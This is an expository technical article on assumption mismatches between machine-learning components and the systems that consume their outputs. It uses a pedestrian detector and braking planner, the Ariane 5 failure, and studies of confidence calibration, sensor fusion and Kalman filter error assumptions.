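# Assumption mismatches between machine-learning components and the systems and people that use their outputs

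## What an assumption mismatch is and why component analysis misses it

Engineers usually build a large system out of parts and test each part against its own specification. More and more of these parts contain machine learning, which means their behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Such a part may find pedestrians in camera images, estimate a patient's risk of falling ill or draft a command for another program to run. A person or another system then acts on the output, and problems can arise at this handover even when every part has passed its tests. In an assumption mismatch, the person or system using the output relies on a property of it that the part's developers never committed to providing.

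In this example, which uses illustrative figures, one team builds a car's pedestrian detector and another builds its braking planner. The detector must achieve at least 95% recall, meaning that it detects at least 95% of the pedestrians in a fixed set of labelled camera frames. It achieves 96% and passes. The planner reads the detector's output ten times a second and decides whether to brake. Its team tests it in simulation, using a stand-in for the detector that misses 4% of pedestrians at random, independently in each frame. The planner needs at least one detection in five consecutive frames to stop in time. The chance of missing the same person in all five is 0.04⁵, about one in ten million, so the planner passes too.

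On the road, the detector's misses are correlated. It finds nearly everyone who walks upright but misses a person wheeling a bicycle in frame after frame, because whatever hid that person in the first frame is still there half a second later. If 4 in every 100 pedestrians stay undetected throughout, the chance of five misses in a row is 4 in 100, and the car eventually hits someone. The detector and the planner both met their specifications, but the planner's team had assumed that misses were independent of one another, which the detector's team had never promised.

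The *component* is the learned model and the pre- and post-processing delivered with it. The *consumer* is whatever acts on the component's output, such as a filter, a planner, other software or a person. The *specification* states in writing what the component must do and under what conditions, and it includes the acceptance tests. An *assumption mismatch* exists when the component meets its specification but the consumer relies on a property that the specification does not guarantee. If a detector reaches only 90% recall when its acceptance test requires more, it has an ordinary defect rather than an assumption mismatch.

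Much of what consumers rely on concerns a component's calibration, coverage or error distribution. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches observed frequency. If a component is well calibrated, about 80% of the outputs it scores 0.8 are right. Coverage is the set of conditions and object types for which the component's stated performance holds. The error distribution is how large the component's errors are, where they occur and how they depend on one another. The collision above came from a mismatched assumption about the error distribution, but the same two parts could also have failed because of a mismatched assumption about calibration or coverage.

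### Why a failure table has no row for it

Safety engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out what happens when a part goes wrong. An FMEA is a table that lists each component's failure modes and traces the effect of each on the system. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the method, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), defines its purpose as finding out how an item or process might fail to perform its function, so that someone can address the problem.

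Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, worked through an FMEA for a forward collision avoidance system, a close relative of the running example. They split the system into components, assigned each component a function and listed the ways in which it could fail, with causes and effects. They then scored each failure from 1 to 5 on severity, on probability of occurrence and on how hard its cause is to detect before release. The product of the scores is the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 125. An illustrative row for the pedestrian detector, in the same format, would look like this:

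| Component | Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the system | Severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detector | Report each pedestrian ahead | Misses pedestrian | Too few similar pedestrians in the training data | Planner does not brake; collision | 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 |

The published row for object detection is less detailed. It lists the failure mode as "erroneous radar and camera", the cause as a software defect or a failed device, the effect as the driver getting no alert, and the score as 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

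The collision has no natural place in such a table. The row "misses pedestrian" already exists, and the team accepts a miss rate of 4% because the planner copes with isolated misses. The missing entry is the planner's dependence on misses not coming in runs. It does not belong under the detector, which is within its specification, or under the planner, which received no detection and correctly did not brake. No component has failed, so listing the ways each component can fail does not reveal the problem.

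In *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a rival method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that accidents can come from unsafe interactions among components that have not failed and that satisfy their requirements. Traditional analysis examines components separately, which they say works only if, among other things, each component behaves the same on its own as it does in the system. On the Mars Polar Lander, for example, sensors on the landing legs gave false signals when the legs deployed. This behaviour was expected, but nobody had included it in the software requirements, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Another of their examples involves rental cars on Washington state ferries. The cars had an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The motion of the ferries triggered the device, and tow trucks had to haul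 the cars ashore.

Some evidence suggests that this blind spot should not be overstated. IEC includes interfaces in the scope of FMEA, so an analyst can add a row for the interface between detector and planner. Sulaman and colleagues analysed the same system with FMEA and with Leveson's method. FMEA found 21 hazards and Leveson's method found 22, with considerable overlap, and about 27% of the shared hazards concerned interactions between components. Leveson's method found at least one interaction hazard that FMEA missed, but FMEA found none that Leveson's method missed. The study covered one system, described from patents and published literature, with one analyst per method, so it cannot settle which method is better, but it does show that an analyst using FMEA can find interaction problems. However, to write "misses come in runs" in an interface row, the analyst must first learn that the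 planner's team assumed they do not, and neither specification contains that information.

### Ariane 5: reused software that followed its specification

A well-documented assumption mismatch predates the use of learned components in safety-critical systems. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement and sends the figures to the main computer. The project had taken this system from Ariane 4 with practically the same software.

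That software included an alignment routine that is useful only before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an old Ariane 4 countdown requirement. The routine computed a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The value could not get that high on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the conversion failed. The unit then reported a failure, stored the details and shut its processor down, as its specification required for any exception.

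The Inquiry Board wrote that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it", and the project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of that specification. The software worked as specified, but the Board blamed design errors as well as specification errors. Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of such a failure and protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload under 80%. Their reasoning that the horizontal value was safe turned out to be faulty. Ariane 5 is a mixed case because the failure involved a design error, but one that was harmless as long as the rocket flew the trajectory its designers had in mind.

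The engineers had also counted on independent errors, much as the planner's team did above. A back-up unit with identical hardware and software ran in parallel, and it had stopped for the same reason one data cycle earlier, at most 72 milliseconds before the active unit. The Board attributed this to a culture that addressed only random hardware failures, against which a spare unit is a sensible defence. The active unit then sent a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

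Tests could have caught the fault, but in the full-flight simulations engineers had replaced the real units with software models because they considered the units already qualified. The Board recommended that reviewers identify all the flight software's implicit assumptions about the values that equipment supplies and check them against the restrictions on that equipment's use. It also said that declaring such restrictions should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency committed to improving the flow of information in both directions, with equipment teams telling system teams how each item behaves normally and in failure, and system teams telling equipment teams how the rocket would use it in flight.

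### What learning adds

Ariane's engineers could find the dangerous conversion by checking each operation in the code, although they then misjudged it. Nobody can check a neural network this way, because no line of its code deals with people wheeling bicycles. Its developers use labelled examples to specify what they want and accept the trained network based on an aggregate score such as recall.

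An aggregate score doesn't show which cases a detector misses. Suppose the detector's test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 300 of whom are wheeling a bicycle. A detector that misses all 300 and finds everyone else has a recall of 97% and passes the 95% test. In general, if the required recall is *r*, the detector can miss every member of any group that makes up no more than 1 − *r* of the test cases and still pass. Two detectors with the same score can also miss different people, and the score gives no assurance about conditions absent from the test set. The specification sets only an average over one collection of examples, so it leaves most of the component's behavior on a given street unspecified.

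Specifications for conventional software can be incomplete too, as in the Ariane case, but for learned components this is normal because the developers often do not know which cases the component gets wrong. The consumer's team has to make its own assumptions about what the specification leaves out.

### The Software Engineering Institute's study of mismatch

Evidence on how assumption mismatches occur in practice comes mainly from interviews. *Component Mismatches Are a Critical Bottleneck to Fielding AI-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Galyardt, 2019) sets out the plan of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, a research centre that the US Department of Defense funds. Data scientists build a model, software engineers integrate it into a larger system and operations staff run the result. These groups often use different vocabularies and, in the public sector,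 probably work in three separate organisations.

Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021) reported the results in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*. They define "ML mismatch" as a problem that arises because someone in one of these roles made an incorrect assumption about an element of the system, with a negative consequence. This is broader than an assumption mismatch as defined above, because it includes problems such as a server with too little memory or a model that someone has to rewrite in another programming language.

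The researchers interviewed 20 practitioners for an hour each between November 2019 and July 2020. Two of them independently judged each passage of the transcripts, and a third reviewed the disagreements until all three agreed. The interviews yielded 140 mismatches. Each mismatch could involve up to three pieces of missing information, so the researchers coded 232 instances of missing information. Of these instances, 36% (about 83) concerned the trained model, 16% the operational environment, 15% the model's task and purpose, 10% the raw data, 9% the development environment, 8% the operational data and 6% the training data.

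| Missing information about the trained model | Share of the group |
|---|---|
| Test cases and data for integration testing | 17% |
| Specifications and programming interfaces | 17% |
| Decisions, assumptions, limitations and constraints | 14% |
| How to interpret the model's output | 14% |
| Programming language, frameworks, tools and libraries | 12% |
| Evaluation metrics and results | 11% |
| Version | 8% |
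| System configuration needed to run the model | 5% |
| Data buffering or time windows | 2% |

The two largest entries fit the argument about learning. One software engineer told the researchers that the data scientists never provided a description of the components, their specifications or a reasonable test. Others received test data but could not turn it into adequate integration tests. A model's correct output is often an acceptable range or an expected ordering rather than one exact value, and the data included no faulty inputs or inputs unlike the training set.

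The entries closest to assumption mismatches are undisclosed limitations and interpretation of output. At 14% each, they come to about a dozen instances each, and together they make up roughly a tenth of the 232. The 36% figure is therefore a poor measure of how common assumption mismatches are.

The survey drew 31 responses, 15 of them from interviewees. The respondents were 16 data scientists, 10 software engineers and 5 people in operations or other roles, and they rated nearly every kind of information as important to share. Lewis and colleagues stress that the roles had different priorities, and the answers give this some support. All 16 data scientists rated evaluation metrics important or very important, compared with 8 of the 10 software engineers, while all 10 engineers did the same for test cases, limitations and output interpretation. With groups this small, the differences come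 down to one or two people. Runtime metrics, the logs and measurements that operators collect from a running system, accounted for 20 instances in the interviews, yet drew the most "not important" ratings in the survey. The researchers attribute those ratings to the shortage of operations staff among the respondents.

All the study's interviewees were contacts from existing or earlier collaborations, and most were data scientists. They or their organisations also supplied the survey sample, so the survey is hardly an independent check. The percentages count remembered examples and do not measure how often mismatches occur or how much harm they do. The interviews also predate the widespread use of language models as software components. The most important limit for what follows is that the researchers left out any problem that sharing information could not have solved, so the data cannot show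 what proportion of problems better documentation would fix.

*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a later and larger study, supports the same general picture but does not provide a second estimate of the percentages. The researchers interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, most of them outside the big technology companies. They found that teams struggled particularly with requirements, the quality and quantity of training data, and integrating data-science and software work. However, Lewis was also on this research team, the sample again leaned towards machine-learning specialists (23, against 9 in software engineering), and the researchers interviewed no clients.

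The institute's remedy was to write the assumptions down in a form that a program can check. Each element of the system has a machine-readable descriptor, a structured file that records its attributes, and a mismatch is expressed as a logical condition over those attributes. Some conditions are simple comparisons, such as whether a model needs more memory than the server has. Others require statistics. Lewis and colleagues sketch a tool that uses a chi-square test, a standard way to check whether counts in the training data and the data arriving in operation differ by more than chance.

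By August 2024 there were eight descriptors: system context, raw data, data pipeline, training data, trained model, development environment, production environment and production data (Lewis, 2024, *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models*). TEC, an open-source tool, lets teams enter and share descriptors and detects mismatches. In the same presentation, Lewis describes model developers who lack requirements and system context, and integrators who lack model documentation and don't know how to test a model. Both groups can record what they know in descriptors. If the detector's training data and the car's camera feed are both on file, a program can compare them even if nobody foresaw the bicycle. But it can flag the planner's assumption that misses are independent only if the planner's team has noticed that assumption and entered it.

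## Confidence scores read as probabilities

Most object detectors attach a score between 0 and 1 to each object they report. A system or person that receives "pedestrian, 0.95" can easily treat the score as a 95% chance that a pedestrian is there and use it in further calculations. A specification that requires 95% recall does not guarantee that this interpretation is correct. High-scoring detections may well be right more often than low-scoring ones, but the scores can still differ greatly from how often the detections are right.

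### Where the score comes from

The last layer of a detector's network produces an unbounded number, or logit, for each class of object. The sigmoid function turns a logit *z* into a score of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 3 becomes 0.95. Detectors that choose among several classes often use softmax instead, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the scores add up to 1. Both functions turn any logits into scores that look like probabilities, and any relation between those scores and how often the detector is right comes only from training.

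Training can also inflate confidence scores. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the score the network gives the right answer. At a logit of 3 the loss is 0.049, and at a logit of 6 it is 0.002. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, larger logits alone reduce the loss further, so training keeps pushing them up. The network still gets some new images wrong, and its scores for those wrong answers are inflated too.

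*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) reports that overconfidence is usually explained by large models' ability to memorise their training data. This is probably only part of the explanation. Lane also cites work showing that logistic regression, a far simpler model, is overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters. However, Minderer and colleagues found that a model's structure affects calibration more than its size does, and that some recent models, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated. Overconfidence is common enough to expect, but someone has to measure it for the specific detector being used.

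### Measuring calibration

Written as a formula, calibration requires that, for every score *s*,

P(correct | score = *s*) = *s*.

Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. A detector can be perfectly calibrated and still nearly useless, for example if it gives every box a score of 0.3 and is right 30% of the time.

Whether a detection counts as correct depends on a matching rule. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) requires the right class and a shared area between the predicted and true boxes that is more than half the area they cover together. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses three-dimensional boxes and requires the predicted and true centres to be within 2 metres of each other. A score that is calibrated under one rule may not be calibrated under the other, and neither rule quite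 measures whether somebody is there, which is what a planner needs. A badly placed box around a real pedestrian can count as an error, while a pedestrian with no box is left out of the calibration calculation because there is no score to check.

Exact scores rarely repeat, so engineers group them into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct detections there, and weights each gap by the bin's size:

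ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b of the N detections fall into bin b. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a detector produces 1,000 detections. It scores 600 of them at 0.95, of which 80% are right, and 400 at 0.30, of which 30% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Now let the same detector also output 9,000 boxes with a score of 0.01, of which 1% are right. The ECE falls to 0.009, although a score of 0.95 is exactly as misleading as before.

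Averaging within a bin can hide just as much miscalibration. Suppose 300 detections are scored at 0.80, 200 of nearby pedestrians and 100 of distant ones. If 90% of the nearby detections and 60% of the distant ones are right, the bin is right 80% of the time overall and contributes nothing to the ECE. Lane describes a diagram that would expose this by splitting each bin into two groups chosen to differ as much as possible, but calls it uncommon. How much position and size matter varies with the detector. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, Küppers (2023) found only a minor link between a box's position and its miscalibration.

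Even a perfectly calibrated detector will show some calibration error in a finite sample. In a bin of 100 detections that each have a 0.8 probability of being right, the observed share of correct detections has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Lane counts 82 major calibration measures, with about ten new ones a year. A specification that requires a detector to be "well calibrated" therefore commits its developers to very little unless it names the measure, the matching rule, the data and the groups.

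### A fusion module that multiplies odds

A fusion module combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is around the car. It commonly uses the odds form of Bayes' rule, where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). The module starts with the prior odds that an object exists and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each report. This ratio is the probability of the report if the object exists divided by its probability if the object does not.

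Detectors output scores, and the module has to convert them. If a score *s* really is the probability that an object exists given the detector's output, the likelihood ratio is

[*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the share of cases in which an object exists. The conversion is valid only if the score is calibrated. With an even prior, π is 0.5, the second bracket equals 1 and the module can simply multiply the odds of the scores.

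Suppose two detectors each report a pedestrian with a score of 0.95. The odds of 0.95 are 19 to 1, so the fused odds are 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, or a probability of 0.997. If detections with that score are right only 80% of the time, each report deserves odds of 4 to 1. The fused odds are then 16 to 1, or 0.941. The two answers look close, but the chance that no object is there is 1 in 17 rather than 1 in 362, about 21 times what the module computes. Each further detector multiplies the discrepancy, as these illustrative figures show:

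| Agreeing detectors | Computed chance of no object | Actual chance of no object | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| 2 | 0.28% | 5.9% | 21 |
| 3 | 0.015% | 1.5% | 106 |

The calculation also assumes that the detectors err independently, and dependence between them would make matters worse.

A tracker, which follows the same object from frame to frame, does the same calculation over time. For example, Küppers's tracker uses a filter that first accounts for the chance that an object has appeared or left since the last frame, then updates the odds with the new score. The tracker sets π to the detector's precision, the share of its detections that are correct.

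Some designs allow for unreliable inputs. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) describes a roadside system in which several sensors send lists of tracked objects to a central module, which calculates the probability that each object exists. The method can assign weight to "unknown" as well as to "exists" and "does not exist", and each sensor has a trust factor that moves weight towards "unknown", which reduces the effect of overconfident reports. But the trust factor is the same for every object a sensor reports, so it cannot correct scores that are accurate for nearby pedestrians but too high for distant ones.

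### A planner that weighs two costs

Let *c_false* be the cost of braking for nothing and *c_miss* the cost of failing to brake for a real person. If the probability of a person is *p*, braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c_false* and carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × *c_miss*. Braking is cheaper when

*p* > *c_false* / (*c_false* + *c_miss*).

With equal costs the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, it is 0.01.

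The planner brakes for the fused pedestrian above whether the probability is 0.997 or 0.941, but the same error does serious harm at the low end of the scale. Suppose both detectors give a spot in the road a pedestrian score of 0.05, and people are actually standing at 20% of the spots with that score. The fused probability is 1 in 362, or 0.3%, which is below the 1% threshold, so the car carries on. The correct figure is 1 in 17, or 5.9%. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss, the expected loss is 0.94 for braking and 5.8 for carrying on. A planner with a low threshold depends almost entirely on the calibration of low scores, and a low aggregate ECE does not show that scores near the threshold are well calibrated.

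Low scores may also never reach the planner. Trackers often discard detections below a fixed cut-off, and *Beyond the Survey* (2026), an empirical study of visual tracking, found that the choice of cut-off had a substantial and nonlinear effect on performance in every tracker it compared. If an upstream module drops everything under 0.5, a planner cannot apply a threshold of 0.01. It has to treat the absence of a detection as a low but unspecified probability. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) makes the related objection that a planner must determine whether a whole path is free of collisions, but a list of separate, possibly wrong detections provides no calibrated risk for the space between them.

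The matching rule also matters. According to *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025), the critical errors for planning algorithms are typically missed objects and overestimated distances. Its proposed measure rejects a detection that places the object's nearest surface more than half a metre too far away. Under a rule that accepts any centre within 2 metres, a pedestrian placed 1.5 metres too far away counts as a correct detection, so calibration under that rule treats this dangerous error the same as a harmless one.

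### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Developers can correct scores after training, without changing the network, by using labelled examples kept out of the training data. Lane notes that research on calibration is about 75 years old, but machine-learning researchers' current interest in it largely dates from a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, who also popularised temperature scaling.

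Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, *T*, which developers choose to minimise the log loss on the held-out examples. In the fusion example, a score of 0.95 has a logit of 2.94, and the true frequency of 0.80 corresponds to a logit of 1.39, so a *T* of about 2.12 corrects the score. The same *T* moves 0.70 to 0.60 and 0.05 to 0.20, and leaves 0.50 unchanged. A single *T* cannot correct scores that are too high in one part of the range and about right in another. Platt scaling adds an offset, which lets developers shift all the logits up or down as well.

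Isotonic regression sorts the held-out detections by score and fits a step function that may rise or stay flat but never fall. It makes no other assumption about the shape of the error. If detections scored around 0.6 are right 50% of the time and an equal number scored around 0.7 are right 40% of the time, it merges the two groups and assigns both 45%. This flexibility requires plenty of data, because a step fitted to only a handful of detections is unreliable. Detections on the same step also lose their order, because they all receive the same probability.

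Both methods change only the score, so they can't restore a missed pedestrian or move a misplaced box. They also use only the score as input, so two detections with the same score get the same correction, whether the pedestrian is near or far and whether it is day or night. The correction therefore stays fixed when conditions change. Suppose developers fit *T* on daytime images, where 80% of detections scored 0.95 are correct, but at night only 60% are. The corrected score is still 0.80 at night. Fusing two such detections gives 0.941 instead of the correct 0.692, so the module computes a 6% chance that there is no object when the true chance is 31%.

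Beemelmanns and colleagues tested these corrections under distribution shift on two 3D detectors, one using cameras and the other lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They fitted the corrections on 40% of a driving dataset's validation images and tested them on the remaining 60%. For the shifted test, they corrupted the data in ten ways at three levels of severity. The table gives the calibration error in percent, averaged over object classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

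| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling, one for all classes | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| Temperature scaling, one per class | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression, one for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic regression, one per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

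A correction fitted to all classes together can hide large errors in individual classes. On normal data, isotonic regression leaves the lidar detector with an error of 9.9% if all classes share one correction and 1.9% if each has its own. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that on corrupted data, corrected detectors end up close to uncorrected ones. Their figures support this for the camera detector with a shared correction, but per-class isotonic regression keeps a good part of its advantage. Even so, its error is higher than the test on normal data suggested, rising almost fourfold for the lidar detector, from 1.9% to 7.1%. The researchers' own method varies the correction according to how closely a detection's internal features resemble those of correct detections in the training data. On corrupted data, it improves the per-class isotonic result only from 7.4% to 7.2% for the camera and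 from 7.1% to 6.9% for lidar.

Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes from one driving dataset and tested them, without adaptation, on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another. The ECE of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. The ECE of DETR, a transformer-based detector, rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night, but DETR was a weak detector in this study even in clear weather, so its results provide little evidence about transformer-based detectors in general. Weather may not explain all of the change, because the clear and bad-weather scenes come from different datasets.

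The study's three detectors from the YOLO family had an ECE of about 0.02 or less in every condition, which Mahin and colleagues take as a sign of reliable confidence. The low ECE may be partly due to large numbers of boxes with scores near zero, as in the example above. Even taken at face value, it gives a planner limited reassurance, because ECE measures how well scores agree with precision and doesn't count the people a detector misses. For YOLO11m, the newest of the three, ECE improved from 0.021 in clear weather to 0.014 at night, while recall for people fell from 55% to 36%.

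*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a study by Kuzucu and colleagues in which isotonic regression improved a detector's calibration on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. It also reviews a study by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector's errors on shifted data were mostly missed objects. Both teams set their score cut-offs on validation data from the training distribution, so neither can guarantee a miss rate once conditions change.

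### What calibration does to a tracker

Küppers tested whether correcting a detector's confidence scores helps a tracker that uses them. He ran a Faster R-CNN detector on the Berkeley DeepDrive tracking dataset, which has 200 driving sequences of about 200 frames each, recorded at five frames a second. He used half the sequences to fit the corrections and to estimate the detector's precision and the chances of objects appearing and disappearing. The tracker updated each object's probability of existence with the odds calculation described above and dropped any track with a probability below 0.3. The evaluation counted only tracks above 0.5.

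He compared raw scores with scores corrected by logistic calibration (a form of Platt scaling), the related beta calibration, and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin. He tested each method with the score alone and in versions that also used the box's position and size. Histogram binning with position and size gave the best tracking accuracy.

| Measure | Raw scores | Histogram binning with position and size |
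|---|---|---|
| Tracking accuracy (MOTA) | 36.8 | 47.4 |
| False positives per frame | 3.06 | 1.41 |
| False negatives per frame | 3.16 | 3.88 |
| Identity switches per object | 2.23 | 1.64 |
| Objects tracked for over 80% of their path | 38% | 27% |
| Objects tracked for under 20% of their path | 18% | 24% |
| ECE of the existence probability | 0.174 | 0.070 |

Every correction raised tracking accuracy to at least 42 but also added false negatives. The raw scores were too high, which kept alive many phantom tracks and some real ones. Correcting the scores lowered them for both kinds of track, so more real objects fell below 0.5.

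Whether the corrected tracker is better depends on who uses it. The accuracy measure, MOTA, subtracts false positives, false negatives and identity switches from a perfect score, with equal weight. Calibration removed 1.65 false positives per frame and added 0.72 false negatives. Leaving identity switches aside, that is an improvement only if a miss is less than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and few people would set the ratio so low for a braking planner. Küppers notes that the extra misses are a potential safety risk and suggests changing the threshold to counteract them. The planner's formula also supports a change. A threshold of 0.5 is right for calibrated probabilities when the two errors are equally bad, and it should be lower when misses are worse. The inflated scores had made 0.5 act as a lower threshold, so correcting them without changing the threshold makes the system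 require a higher probability before it reports a person.

The experiment used one detector and a tracker that Küppers built to demonstrate the idea. The test sequences came from the same dataset as those used for the corrections, so the experiment does not show whether the gain would hold if the weather changed.

Other trackers use the same score to judge how accurately a detector has placed an object. *Deep LG-Track* (2025) uses it to adjust the measurement noise assumed by a Kalman filter, which combines a predicted position with a measured one according to how uncertain each is. BoostTrack, as *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes it, assumes that high-scoring detections tend to have more accurate geometry and appearance. These designs can work well, but calibration as defined above would not justify them, because it concerns how often a detection is correct, not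 how far off its box is.

Even when confidence scores rank positional errors well, they can misstate the size of those errors. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng et al., 2026) examined seven models that reconstruct a scene's geometry from images and output a confidence for every pixel. Across 13 datasets, the confidence ranked errors quite well but implied too little uncertainty. Training had used the confidence as a weight in the loss, while downstream systems read it as a measure of uncertainty. The paper's correction needs two constants for each combination of model and dataset, so a downstream system that moves to new data cannot rely on the old constants.

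Küppers also recalibrated the detector's estimates of its positional error before passing them to a Kalman filter. This made much less difference than correcting the existence scores. The best method raised tracking accuracy from 36.8 to 37.7. One variant, which also estimated how errors in a box's position and size vary together, lowered accuracy to 34.9 even though its estimates were the best calibrated by one measure. Küppers suspects that its narrower error ranges led the tracker to match fewer detections to existing tracks, and he suggests retuning the filter's noise settings together with the correction.

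## What filters and planners assume about errors

A confidence score concerns whether an object is present, but a tracker must also estimate the object's position from a series of slightly inaccurate measurements. Many trackers do this with a Kalman filter, which relies on the measurement errors having specific properties. Meeting a recall requirement does not guarantee any of these properties.

### How a Kalman filter treats measurement errors

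The filter treats each measurement as the truth plus an error:

z_k = H x_k + v_k.

Here x_k is the true state at time step *k*, such as a pedestrian's position and speed, H selects the part of the state that the sensor measures, and v_k is the error. The filter assumes that the errors average to zero, E[v_k] = 0, and have a known covariance matrix R, which describes how widely they spread and how errors in different directions vary together. It also assumes that errors at different times are uncorrelated, E[v_k v_jᵀ] = 0 whenever *k* ≠ *j*. The standard version also assumes that the errors follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. According to Küppers, engineers can fix R in advance, or the filter can take it from the detector's own estimate of its positional uncertainty, which changes from box to box.

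Suppose a pedestrian stands still in front of a parked car and a detector measures her distance with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the filter starts with no prior information, its estimate is the average of the measurements. The variance it computes after *n* measurements is R/n, where R is the variance it assumes for each measurement, here 0.5² = 0.25. After 25 measurements that is 0.25/25 = 0.01, a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The filter computes this figure from R and *n* alone, so it would be the same however widely the measurements were scattered.

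If the detector places her 0.4 metres too far away every time, averaging does not remove the error. The estimate is off by about four of the filter's standard deviations after 25 measurements. After 100 it is off by eight, because the computed uncertainty has halved and the error has not changed.

Biases like this occur in practice. Geissler and colleagues saw misoriented roadside sensors in real installations, possibly caused by poor calibration or the air blast of passing vehicles. Turning a sensor by one degree shifts the measured position of an object 50 metres away sideways by nearly 0.9 metres. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found signs of bias in learned detectors that combine a car's sensors with roadside ones. They rescored the detectors under a rule that penalises boxes placed farther from the car than the real object. Average precision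 (a standard detection score) fell from 67% to 56% for the combined lidar detector, and from 57% to 55% for a detector using only the car's own lidar.

Heavy-tailed errors, in which very large errors are more common than a Gaussian predicts, cause a different problem. Suppose the 26th measurement lands on a lamp post 5 metres behind the pedestrian. The filter gives it a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.25), or about 4%, which moves the estimate by 19 centimetres, nearly twice the estimate's standard deviation. The filter then lowers its variance as it would after an ordinary measurement. If the outlier were the second measurement instead, it would move the estimate by 2.5 metres.

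Persistent errors are probably the most typical kind for a learned detector, for the same reason that its misses come in runs. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.9, then 25 measurements contain about as much information as two independent ones. The true standard deviation of the estimate is then 35 centimetres, but the filter still computes 10 centimetres.

Those runs can be very long. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a camera-and-lidar detector missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, or some 160 frames. The detector's recall for cars on the same dataset was 56%. If its misses had been independent, the chance of 160 in a row would have been about 1 in 10⁵⁷.

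During a run of missed detections, a Kalman filter relies on its motion model alone. *Beyond Kalman Filters* (2024) reports that the filter's errors then build up quickly, often until the predicted box drifts out of the image. To make the comparison with learned filters fairer, the study excluded stretches of five or more consecutive misses, although these would matter most to a braking planner.

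In *Incorporating Data Uncertainty in Object Tracking Algorithms*, Muthali, Laine and Tomlin (2021) argue that a neural detector's errors come mainly from input unlike its training data, and that the statistics trackers rely on (measurement noise, false-positive rates and missed-detection rates) do not capture this. If they are right, measuring the noise covariance R more carefully on familiar scenes will not solve the problem.

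### Testing a filter for overconfidence

Engineers can check a filter's computed uncertainty against its actual errors with the normalized estimation error squared:

NEES = eᵀ P⁻¹ e,

where e is the estimate minus the true state and P is the covariance that the filter computes. For a single quantity, it is the squared error divided by the variance. If the filter's assumptions hold, the NEES follows a chi-squared distribution and averages the number of dimensions in the state. A higher average means the filter is overconfident, and a lower one means it is too cautious. Root-mean-square error cannot show either, as *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) points out, because it ignores the uncertainty that the filter computes.

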